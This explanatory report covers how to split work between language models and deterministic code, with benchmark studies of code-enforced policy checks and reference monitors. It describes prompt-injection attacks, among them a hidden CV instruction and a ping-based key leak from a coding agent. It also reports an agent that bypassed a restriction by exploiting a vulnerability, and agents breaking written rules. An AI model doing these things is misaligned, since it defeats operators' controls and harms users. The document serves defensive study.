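# Dividing Work Between Language Models and Deterministic Code in High-Stakes Systems

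## What does it mean to divide work between a language model and ordinary code?

A language model is a system trained on text that produces text, including structured data and requests to use other software. Companies now use language models in work where a mistake costs money or does harm, such as paying refunds or keeping pharmaceutical records. Many of them divide this work between the model and ordinary code. The model does the intent interpretation, which means turning a person's words or documents into a structured statement of what the person wants. Ordinary code does the rule enforcement by allowing an action, blocking it, or escalating it to a person.

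The split reflects the different strengths and weaknesses of the two kinds of software. Deterministic code gives the same output whenever its inputs and stored state are the same, and a programmer can inspect it line by line. It handles free text badly, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a customer might ask for money back. A language model handles varied wording well. It builds its answer by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. The same request can produce different answers on different runs.

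### Tool calls, agents and prompt injection

On its own, a language model only produces text. To make it useful, developers give it a list of operations it may request, and separate code carries them out. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a tool call, a structured request for software to do something. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request consists of a tool's name (get_weather), an identifier and two inputs, the city of San Francisco and the unit Celsius. The developer's code reads those fields, runs the matching function and returns the result to the model.

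The developer fixes the form of the fields by supplying a schema, which specifies the fields that must appear and the type of value each may hold. Engineers call text in this form structured output. A tool call is only data until some code acts on it, so the application can check it first. *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, teaching material from Aalto University, includes this check in the basic loop, where the application inspects and validates the request before it executes anything. An enforcement point is a place in the software where code checks the rules and which an action must pass through to take effect.

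An agent is a language model that acts through tools and chooses each step based on the information it has received so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines an agent as working with little or no human oversight, though many commercial products called agents have substantial oversight.

Agents read a lot of text that their owners did not write, and a model may take some of it as instructions. This security problem is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers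 fixed by strictly separating commands from data so that the database engine could never run data as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from the text it is given. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this, and advises builders to put deterministic limits on what a system can do instead of relying on filters to keep hostile text out.

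### Policies and business rules engines

A policy is the set of rules, in words or in code, that determines which actions are allowed. People were putting policies into code long before language models existed. Since the early 1990s, companies have sold business rules engines, programs that store rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action" separately from the rest of an organisation's software. This lets a manager change a discount or a lending limit without asking programmers to rebuild the application. Banks and insurers were early users. Each rule tests one or more predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the order is less than 30 days old".

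A rules engine can only use facts that have been entered into fields. For decades, people entered them through a web form, or a clerk read a letter and typed in the details. A language model can fill in the fields from the letter, and the engine doesn't have to change.

### One refund request, from message to payment

Customer service is a natural example because it was the most common main use of agents in *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people that the software company LangChain ran in late 2025. The example here is an invented retailer with four rules. It refunds items within 30 days of delivery, never refunds more than the customer paid, never refunds an item twice, and sends any refund above $200 to a member of staff. A logged-in customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 leaks all over the counter and asks for the money back.

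Before the model receives the message, code attaches the customer's account number, which it takes from the login rather than from anything the customer typed. The model then fills in four fields: the type of request (refund), the order number (48213), the item (kettle) and the reason (faulty). It decides the type and reason by interpreting the message as a request for money rather than a replacement, and by classifying a leak as a fault.

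Code then checks that the order number has five digits and that the reason comes from a fixed list. It looks up the order in the retailer's system of record, the database the retailer treats as authoritative for its orders. The entry shows a kettle at $64, delivered 19 days ago to the same account, with no earlier refund. Next, code tests the four predicates. Nineteen days is within 30, $64 is no more than the customer paid, no one has refunded the kettle before, and $64 is below the $200 limit. All four hold, so code approves the refund, sends $64 to the original card and records the payment. The model's only remaining task is to write the reply, and it makes no decisions about the money.

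Suppose the customer had added a sentence claiming that a manager had already approved $500. The model might well accept the claim, but the payment would not change, because there is no field for an amount and the payment code takes its figure from the order record. An ordinary misreading can do more damage than this false claim. If the customer mentions two recent orders, the model may pick the wrong one, and every later check will pass.

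The retailer could also add a rule that after 14 days only faulty goods qualify. The kettle would still qualify for a refund, but only because the model labelled it "faulty". Code would enforce the rule, but the outcome would be determined by a semantic judgment, which is a decision about what words or situations mean.

### Four arrangements

In the kettle refund, the model extracts facts and code decides. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a real workflow that divides the work the same way. The paper studies automations that users had published for n8n, a tool for linking online services. In this workflow, a model extracts the vendor and the amounts from an uploaded invoice. Code then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with existing records and chooses where to send it. Ambiguous invoices go to a person,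 who marks them as paid or unpaid or archives them.

An agent has more freedom when the model proposes an action and code can block it. The retailer's agent might chat with the customer, look at the order history and then issue a tool call to refund $64. The agent chooses what to do and when, and the code can only refuse. Refusing is useful only if the agent can't get around it. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering. One described an agent in production that ran into a restriction on broadcasting messages, spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and bypassed the restriction.

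Some builders do the reverse and have code run the process, calling the model at fixed steps. Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, describes a program that works through a list of coding tasks. An ordinary loop waits for tests, fetches the next task and sends finished work to the shared repository. It calls a coding agent only for jobs such as writing the code for a task or repairing a failed build. Richardson had found that an agent given the whole list sometimes stopped partway. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) applies the same idea to customs codes. It argues that when the stages of a task are stable and known in advance, fixing them makes results less variable, makes debugging easier and gives tighter control of cost.

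A fixed process does not enforce anything by itself, though. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform for building recommendation systems at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The platform follows the principle that a model should have autonomy at decision points but not over whole pipelines. Its quality checks, which include validating data formats and having engineers review code, are conventions that teams agree to follow rather than hard gates in production.

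The model can also do its part before any customer arrives, by drafting rules that code applies later. It might read the retailer's returns policy and write the 30-day check for a programmer to review. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a similar method that extracts fixed workflows from records of how agents solved operational problems. These workflows run without a model, so they use no tokens, compared with an estimated 10,000 to 50,000 for a task run by an agent.

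The number of cases a mistake affects depends on the arrangement. A model that misreads one customer's message gets one refund wrong, while a model that writes a faulty rule can affect many. If it writes "30 days from purchase" where the policy means delivery, every borderline refund will be wrong until somebody notices, though a person can catch the mistake before the rule goes live. Real systems often mix the arrangements. For example, the same company may use an agent with a veto for refunds and a fixed process for invoices.

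### Repeatable or correct, valid or permitted

The misdrafted 30-day rule is deterministic, so it gives the same wrong answer every time. Repeatability makes an error easier to find and fix permanently, and it lets an auditor reconstruct why a customer got a refusal, but it is not evidence that the rule was right.

Language models have the opposite problem, because a model can be right today and wrong tomorrow on identical input. One builder whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed could run the same model with the same surrounding software twice and get different scores, and had no easy way to tell whether chance or a design flaw was responsible. A model's behaviour can also change when its supplier updates it, even if the team using it has changed none of its own code.

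A second confusion is to assume that a correctly formatted request is also accurate and permitted. A schema can guarantee that a refund request contains a five-digit order number and an amount in dollars, but not that the order number is the one the customer meant. A request can also be correctly formatted and accurate but still break the rules, because the order is 45 days old. Format requires a schema check, permission requires a policy check, and accuracy requires a comparison with a trusted record, if one exists.

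The invoice workflow is missing part of that. Tang and colleagues note that its checks catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data but do not fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice. A plausible but wrong amount could therefore pass the checks.

### How common constrained designs are

The most detailed evidence on working systems comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 practitioners. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows, in which engineers set the order of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, though the agent works freely within each task. Only one team allowed unconstrained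 exploration, and it kept the agent in an isolated test environment. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

Those last figures come from fewer than the full 306 respondents. Only 86 had a system in production or pilot use, and 60 answered the question about steps. The researchers began their interviews with large technology companies in their professional network and expanded from there. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The survey was distributed through a Berkeley summit, an industry meetup, an online course and social media. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

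Nor does a short, predefined workflow prove that code enforces the rules. The refund policy could sit in the prompt, the text given to the model, at every one of those steps. Tang and colleagues get nearer to the question by tracing what happens to model output in 6,003 public n8n workflows:

| Route from the model's output to an outside action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Through logic, parsing or validation | 41.8% |
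| Direct, with no check detected | 26.5% |
| Through human approval | 2.8% |
| No outside action found | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 6.2% |

The 41.8% figure is generous because it counts steps that only tidy the format. A workflow is also counted if just one of its paths includes such a step, even if its other paths run straight to an action. Many public templates are demonstrations, which may partly explain why human approval is so rare in them.

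Other recent studies asked different questions but also found limits on how freely AI agents operate. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews about software development with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. In production, seven companies had gone no further than assistants, four used agents for bounded tasks, and one had agents delegating work to each other under human direction. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 conference talks by practitioners and found that end-to-end automation often relied on tightly controlled workflows, while interactive assistants had more freedom.

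Vendors' figures need more care. LangChain reports that 57% of its respondents had agents in production. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* puts the figure at 51%, but only 24% had deployed anything that met ChapsVision's own definition of a true agent, so the results depend heavily on what respondents count as an agent. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on usage data from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software, found that 59% of requests to agent applications involved a single service call. It also found that 69% of the text going into models consisted of standing instructions, which include policy definitions and guidance on tools, so many rules are evidently still written in prompts.

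People who build agents tend to think that important limits should not be left to the prompt. In a survey of 80 builders by Lyu and colleagues, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the prompt, for instance by intercepting tool calls or restricting access. Interviewees also described teams that knew the risks but skipped safeguards for the sake of performance. The ratings are opinions, so measuring how much better a rule works in code than in a prompt requires an experiment that tests both.

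## Does enforcing rules in code work better than telling the model the rules?

For rules that code can check, enforcing them in code worked better than only telling the model the rules in the controlled comparisons published since late 2025. Agents given only a written policy regularly break it, and a check in code stops the calls that its rules forbid. The effect on task completion is smaller and less certain. The completion rate rose by several points in some tests and fell in others, and strict rules blocked a lot of legitimate work.

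### A benchmark with written policies and simulated customers

Most of the comparisons use τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench") or its predecessor, τ-bench. Both benchmarks test customer-service agents on a fixed set of scored tasks. The agent receives a company's written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. Another language model plays the customer. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, some tasks require the agent to make a change correctly, and others require it to refuse because the policy forbids what the customer wants. The agent passes if the database ends in the right state and the conversation meets any other conditions for the task.

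An agent that cancels a ticket it should have left alone fails because the database is wrong at the end. But an agent can still pass after breaking a rule along the way if the final database is correct, so the score only partly measures compliance.

### How FORGE checks an action

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested FORGE, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it.

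The links are useful because the same call can be harmless or harmful depending on what led to it. An agent can safely email a summary to an outside address if it has read only public documents. The same email is dangerous if the agent has read a secret file and a stranger's document with instructions to send that file out. FORGE can distinguish the two cases by following the links backwards from the email.

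FORGE holds each call the agent proposes and turns the call and its history into a list of facts. It tests these facts against rules written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. Datalog always reaches an answer, and it always gives the same answer for the same facts. If any rule denies the call, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule would allow it. FORGE then tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

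One of the airline rules covers cancellations. The policy allows a customer to cancel a business-class ticket, a flight that the airline itself has cancelled, a booking made within the last 24 hours, or a booking with insurance that covers the customer's reason. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), Retrieved(r), not CancellationAllowed(r).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". FORGE denies action *a* if *a* cancels reservation *r*, the agent has already looked up *r*, and nothing shows that *r* qualifies.

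Suppose a customer bought an uninsured economy ticket three days ago and pleads with the agent to cancel it, saying the purchase was an accident. The agent looks up the reservation and issues the cancellation call. The first two conditions hold, but the Datalog engine cannot derive the third, that the booking is eligible. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so FORGE blocks the call. A separate rule stops an agent from cancelling a reservation it has not looked up.

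Most of the facts this rule depends on come from the airline's records, but FORGE has to extract the customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation.

### What FORGE changed

Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task four times with FORGE and four times without it, for a total of 1,968 trials in each condition. Every agent had the full written policy in its prompt, so the experiment compares telling the model the rules with both telling it and enforcing them. It did not test enforcement without the written policy.

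| Domain and model | Success, prompt only (%) | Success, with FORGE (%) | All four attempts succeed, prompt only (%) | All four attempts succeed, with FORGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Airline: GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| Airline: average | 74.7 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 67.3 |
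| Retail: Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Retail: GPT-5.2 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Retail: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5 | 87.3 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Retail: average | 86.3 | 87.4 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

GPT-5.2 gained most in the airline tasks, and Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE than without it. FORGE blocked Gemini in only two of the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini's losses came from the other 48, so they are probably due to chance. Gemini's rate of succeeding four times out of four fell by eight points with almost no intervention from FORGE, which gives an idea of how noisy the figures are.

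The gains came from cases where FORGE blocked at least one action. Across the three models, this happened in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task. The success rate in those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. In retail, FORGE blocked at least one action in 72 of 342 combinations, and the success rate in those rose from 74.0% to 82.3%. In the rest, it fell slightly, from 89.5% to 88.8%.

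The researchers sorted the combinations by what happened in the runs with FORGE, so a task where an agent broke the rules only in the prompt-only runs counts as one where FORGE did nothing. The split is good evidence of where the gain came from, but the 31-point rise does not estimate FORGE's effect on a typical violation.

Blocking a call can help an agent finish its task, because a wrong change to the database usually makes the task fail and the agent can learn from the denial what it missed. Agents succeeded in 52 of the 68 airline trials with a block and in 108 of the 131 retail trials with one. The most common airline denials were for trying to cancel ineligible reservations (42 calls) and trying to add bags nobody had asked for (22). In retail, FORGE stopped 24 calls because of where the refund would go.

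Results like these depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that FORGE raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected airline and retail tasks, a far larger gain than on the full set.

The median check took under a millisecond. The average airline task went from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and retail tasks stayed at about 64 seconds. Model costs rose by less than 4%.

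### How often agents broke the rules

FORGE prevented any call that its rules denied from taking effect. Palumbo and colleagues searched the 1,368 prompt-only retail trials for breaches of two rules that the benchmark's scoring does not check directly. In 17 trials, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. In 11 cases, the agent changed a delivery address after modifying an order's items, which the policy forbids, and nine of these still received full marks.

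Three leading models often broke a rule that was in their instructions but not enforced in code. Both policies tell the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but FORGE's rules left this out and the benchmark does not score it. Without FORGE, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of the airline turns that used tools. With FORGE, they did so in 34.0%, so enforcing other rules did not noticeably improve compliance with this one.

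The same researchers measured compliance more directly in a system whose agents look for links between drugs and health outcomes. The agents needed approval before querying drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Over 15 trials, agents with only prompt instructions made 40 unapproved queries. In another 15 trials, FORGE blocked 40 attempts at unapproved queries, and the agents then asked for approval and continued. All final answers were correct in both sets of trials, and the average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 seconds without it.

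### A refund to the wrong account

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench customer who had paid by credit card, returned the whole order and wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The customer was scripted to complain if the agent refused. The prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund the PayPal account.

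Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, allows a call to the refund tool only if the payment method in the call matches the one recorded for the order or its identifier contains the text "gift_card". With this condition, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a person. The condition is a little looser than the policy, because an identifier containing "gift_card" does not prove that the customer already has that card.

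FORGE checks a call after the model has finished it, whereas Agent-C checks the call as the model produces it. Agent-C keeps a record of earlier calls and their results, so it can enforce rules about order, such as identifying a customer before opening their account. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, tests whether the new call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate an alternative. Agent-C can go back and replace a single argument if the model's weights are public, but it has to request a whole new call if the model is available only through a company's service.

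With Agent-C, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Models with public weights started much lower, averaging 37.8% compliance. DynaGuard, a guard that uses a second language model to judge the agent's output, raised that average to 73.8%, while Agent-C raised it to 100%.

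The 100% figures are unsurprising, because a system that refuses every call its rules forbid will always comply with those rules. For this reason, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which tests similar guardrails, counts violations only in runs without guardrails. The informative figures are how often unguarded agents break the rules and how many tasks agents complete under enforcement.

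Yu and colleagues avoided some of this circularity by generating their rules automatically and scoring the results against a separate encoding of the policy. Their agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model. The share of its database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The 66.3% starting point drops to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the customer confirmation rule, which allows confirmation for a batch of changes.

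### When enforcement lowers success

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reported a less favourable result with five Qwen models small enough to run on modest hardware. In 1,390 τ²-bench conversations without the guard, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. With the guard they made none, but overall task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

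In that version, the guard reported only that the agent's call had not run. When the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the success rate was 70.9%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate without a guard. Agents also repeated themselves less, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

Each of FORGE's denials came with a reason, so part of its gains may come from reminding the agent of the right rule at the right moment. A prompt that gave the same reminders without blocking anything would be a stronger baseline than a long policy at the start of the conversation, but FORGE's experiment did not include such a prompt.

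### Changing the software and leaving the model alone

Rule checks are one part of the software around a model, called the harness. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, adapted the whole harness and left the model unchanged. They had GPT-5.5 study failed attempts by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and propose fixes. These included clearer tool descriptions, short written procedures, checks that stop a call before it runs, and warnings when the agent gets stuck in a loop. They kept a new version of the harness only if it raised success on training tasks, then froze the harness and tested it on unseen tasks.

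The small model's success rose from 35% to 60% on airline tasks, from 48% to 63% on retail tasks and from 25.8% to 90% on a set of telecom tasks. The same harness helped stronger models less. Across seven test environments, it raised scores by an average of 2.8 points for GPT-5.5, 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Removing the pre-execution checks cut the small model's airline success by 61.7% in relative terms, far more than removing any other part. In telecom, the warnings about getting stuck in loops mattered most. The harness also beat rewriting the prompt alone in all seven environments. However, two of its four parts are text for the model to read, and Xu and colleagues measured task success rather than rule-breaking. Their study is good evidence that a model's surroundings affect how well it works, but weaker evidence about whether enforcing rules in code works better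 than stating them in the prompt.

### Who wrote the rules, and what they blocked

The team that built FORGE also wrote its rules, several dozen for each domain, and tested them on a public benchmark. Rules written by people who know the benchmark's tasks may work better on those tasks than with real customers. One of FORGE's airline rules has a predicate for customers who say they booked by mistake, and one of the paper's example tasks involves such a customer. Real airlines hear the same excuse, so the match doesn't prove that the rule was written to fit the benchmark. Xu and colleagues guard against this problem better by using separate training and test tasks.

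Rules in code can also be stricter than the policy they are supposed to enforce. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that two of their rules are stricter, and those two accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls their guard stopped.

The cost of strict rules is clearest in tests with prompt injection. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. Their baseline was a GPT-4o agent with a prompt-based defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. They then added two alternative sets of FORGE rules:

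| Defence | Attacks that succeed (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1 | 83.7 |
| Plus rules that trace where each destination or target came from | 0.9 | 62.5 |
| Plus rules that bar consequential actions after the agent reads untrusted text | 0.6 | 33.2 |

With the same enforcement program, completion of ordinary tasks fell 21 points under one set of rules and 50 under the other, for almost the same protection. Sankar and colleagues saw a large loss on another security benchmark when they let agents read records but not change them. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it hardly changed in telecom, where the tasks rarely required changing records.

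A mistake in a single rule can do similar damage. One policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. Yu and colleagues' software turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. When they replayed old conversations, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had passed, so they caught the error before the rule went live.

Enforcing rules in code also helps less when the model rarely breaks them, as Gemini's airline results show. The models used in the FORGE and Agent-C experiments now have successors, which may follow written rules better.

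### Does the same request get the same answer?

Repeatability is another reason to put rules in code. To get the same answer on every run, developers usually set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, so at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. However, providers process many requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how the arithmetic is rounded. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

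In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured how consistently five models repeated their output on financial tasks such as answering questions about bank filings and writing database queries. They ran each task 16 times per condition. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave identical output every time. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). They conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better, but five models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

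The way a provider runs the model may matter more. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested one 31-billion-parameter model on the same 70 prompts under two settings, with eight requests in progress at a time. When the model used arithmetic designed to be unaffected by how requests are grouped, each prompt gave byte-identical output every time, across 350 outputs in total. With that feature off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. The run took 18% longer with the feature on.

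Companies that rent a model usually can't choose such settings. Suzuki also tested 14 commercial deployments, made up of seven models on two services each. Each deployment judged whether public FDA documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, and received every prompt five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one prompt, and the least stable changed it on 18 of 70 within a day.

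One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Claude Opus 5.5 assessed the same documents five times and answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The evidence that models cited varied even more than their verdicts. On a single day, Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts and its cited passages on 23.

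Most deployments could not run at temperature zero. Eight rejected the setting, and four accepted it but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero. It changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. Suzuki measured consistency, not accuracy. Suzuki also works for the company that built the repeatable system used for comparison, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

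Rules in code give the same decision whenever the inputs are the same, but the information the model supplies can still vary between runs. Even with FORGE enforcing the airline rules, about a third of the model-task combinations failed at least once in four attempts. Under the invented retailer's rule about faulty goods, if the model labels the leaking kettle "faulty" on one run and "worn out" on the next, the customer will get a refund the first time and a refusal the second.

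## Which checks can be written completely in code?

A check needs no judgment of meaning when it runs if it meets three conditions:

1. Every fact it relies on comes from a system of record or another source that neither the customer nor the model can alter.
2. Every predicate has a fixed definition.
3. Every case has a defined outcome, including cases where a fact is missing.

A check that meets all three is fully specifiable. The invented retailer's 30-day limit qualifies because the delivery date comes from the order record, code can subtract one date from another, and the retailer can decide in advance to send any order with no delivery date to a person. In *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for turning government regulations into executable rules. They think the method suits requirements that are "well specified, operationally measurable,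 and amenable to deterministic evaluation".

The proposed action doesn't have to come from a trusted source, because it is what the code checks. A model may supply the order number, as long as code takes the price, date and owner from the record for that order. Trusted records can still be wrong. If a courier marks a parcel as delivered two days before it arrives, code will count from the wrong date.

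Missing facts are easy to overlook because software still produces a result without them. FORGE's airline rule, for example, blocks a cancellation if the facts that would make the booking eligible are missing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) takes a similar approach in its mathematical model of agent guardrails, which forbids every case that no rule covers.

### Eight kinds of check

Most rules in a refund or payment policy combine a few kinds of check:

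| Kind of check | Example rule | Trusted facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | `order_number` has exactly five digits | None |
| Arithmetic | `refund = price_paid - earlier_refunds` | Order and payment records |
| Threshold | `if refund > 200, escalate` | The limit set in the policy |
| Identity and permission | `order.account = login.account` | The login and the order record |
| Membership of a list | `payee in approved_payees` | A list that only authorised staff can edit |
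| Order of steps | `allow refund only after identify_customer succeeds` | A log of completed calls |
| Running total | `spent_today + amount <= daily_cap` | The payment ledger and a clock |
| Where data came from | `deny upload(f) if f is an unmodified copy of the customer list` | A log of every copy and edit |

A list check gives exact answers even when the list is badly chosen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it could run ping, a command for testing network connections, without asking. The check recognised ping correctly but put no limit on what followed it, so an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them to the attacker as part of the address it pinged.

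Checks on running totals, the order of steps and the origin of data also need a memory of earlier events. Ray's example of a running total is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient:

```
spent(k, w) + v <= c
```

Here *k* is the recipient, *w* the day, *v* the new amount and *c* the cap. The day has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could set the date could start a new total at any time. The code must also read and update the total in a single step. Otherwise two $60 payments that arrive together could both pass a $100 cap, if each check ran before the other payment was recorded in the ledger.

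How precisely code can check a rule about where data came from depends on how clearly the log records each tool's actions. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, includes a rule against uploading a copy of a certain data file if the copy has not been rewritten since. The rule can refer to copying and writing directly if each has its own tool, but if the agent uses a general command line, each event is only a string of text and the rule can only approximate those operations. The log may also contain text from outsiders. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that more discriminating policies on two security benchmarks depended on parts of the record that an attacker could write into. Such a policy fails the condition about trusted sources, even if nobody can tamper with the log afterwards.

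*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* sorted 126 requirements from three benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. These were 42 of 51 requirements for customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for medical records. Only five of the 93 needed rules about the order of steps or the flow of data. Simpler methods were enough for the other 88: checks on single calls, fixed formats, fixed confirmation prompts and reply templates.

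The requirements that code could not enforce were about tone, invented information, common sense and the order of topics in a conversation. Code can require one tool call to come before another, but it cannot easily check whether an agent asked about the passenger before asking about the trip.

The 74% applies to policies that were already fairly precise, so the figure may well be lower for a typical company handbook. The same researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 49 had no stated requirements and 19 had only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven had rules precise enough to verify. Two of the three policies behind the 74% came from those seven, and a language model wrote the third, a policy for medical records.

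### The reference monitor

A complete check is useless if an agent can avoid it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, dealt with this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a legitimate user who wrote a malicious program. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

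- It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker can simply change its answers.
- It must always run. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same protection and testing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the operating system suspended this check while it did jobs such as input and output for the user, so the check did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken into it.

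In an agent, the enforcement point in front of the tools serves as the monitor. A refund check is guaranteed to run only if the agent has no other route to the payment system, such as a command line and a stored password. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component that might attack the checking software. The monitor can consist of several enforcement points, as long as together they cover every action that matters.

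Anderson's reference monitor depends on working hardware and on other systems to identify users, protect the equipment and secure communications. In the kettle refund, the account number comes from the login, so a thief with the customer's password would pass every check.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines the limit for monitors that watch one run of a program and stop it before a step that would break the policy.

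Such a monitor observes only the current run, so the policy must be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own. The monitor cannot observe future steps, and the run might end at any moment, so it cannot allow a violation that a later step might correct. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, a technical term for rules that some bad thing never happens. Every run that breaks a safety property contains a point beyond repair. In symbols, a policy *G* (the set of acceptable runs) is a safety property if, for every run *s*:

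```
s not in G  =>  there is a step i such that, for every continuation t,
                (first i steps of s) followed by t is not in G
```

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state and blocks any later attempt to send. Every kind of check in the table can take this form, because each forbids a particular step depending on what has already happened. Recent agent monitors rely on the same theory. *VIGIL* (2026), for example, checks the record of a run, which is always finite, against rules about the order of steps.

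Because of this limit, a monitor cannot enforce a promise that something will eventually happen. Schneider gives the example of a seller who takes payment for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting altogether. No partial run can show that the promise has been broken, since the seller could still provide the service later.

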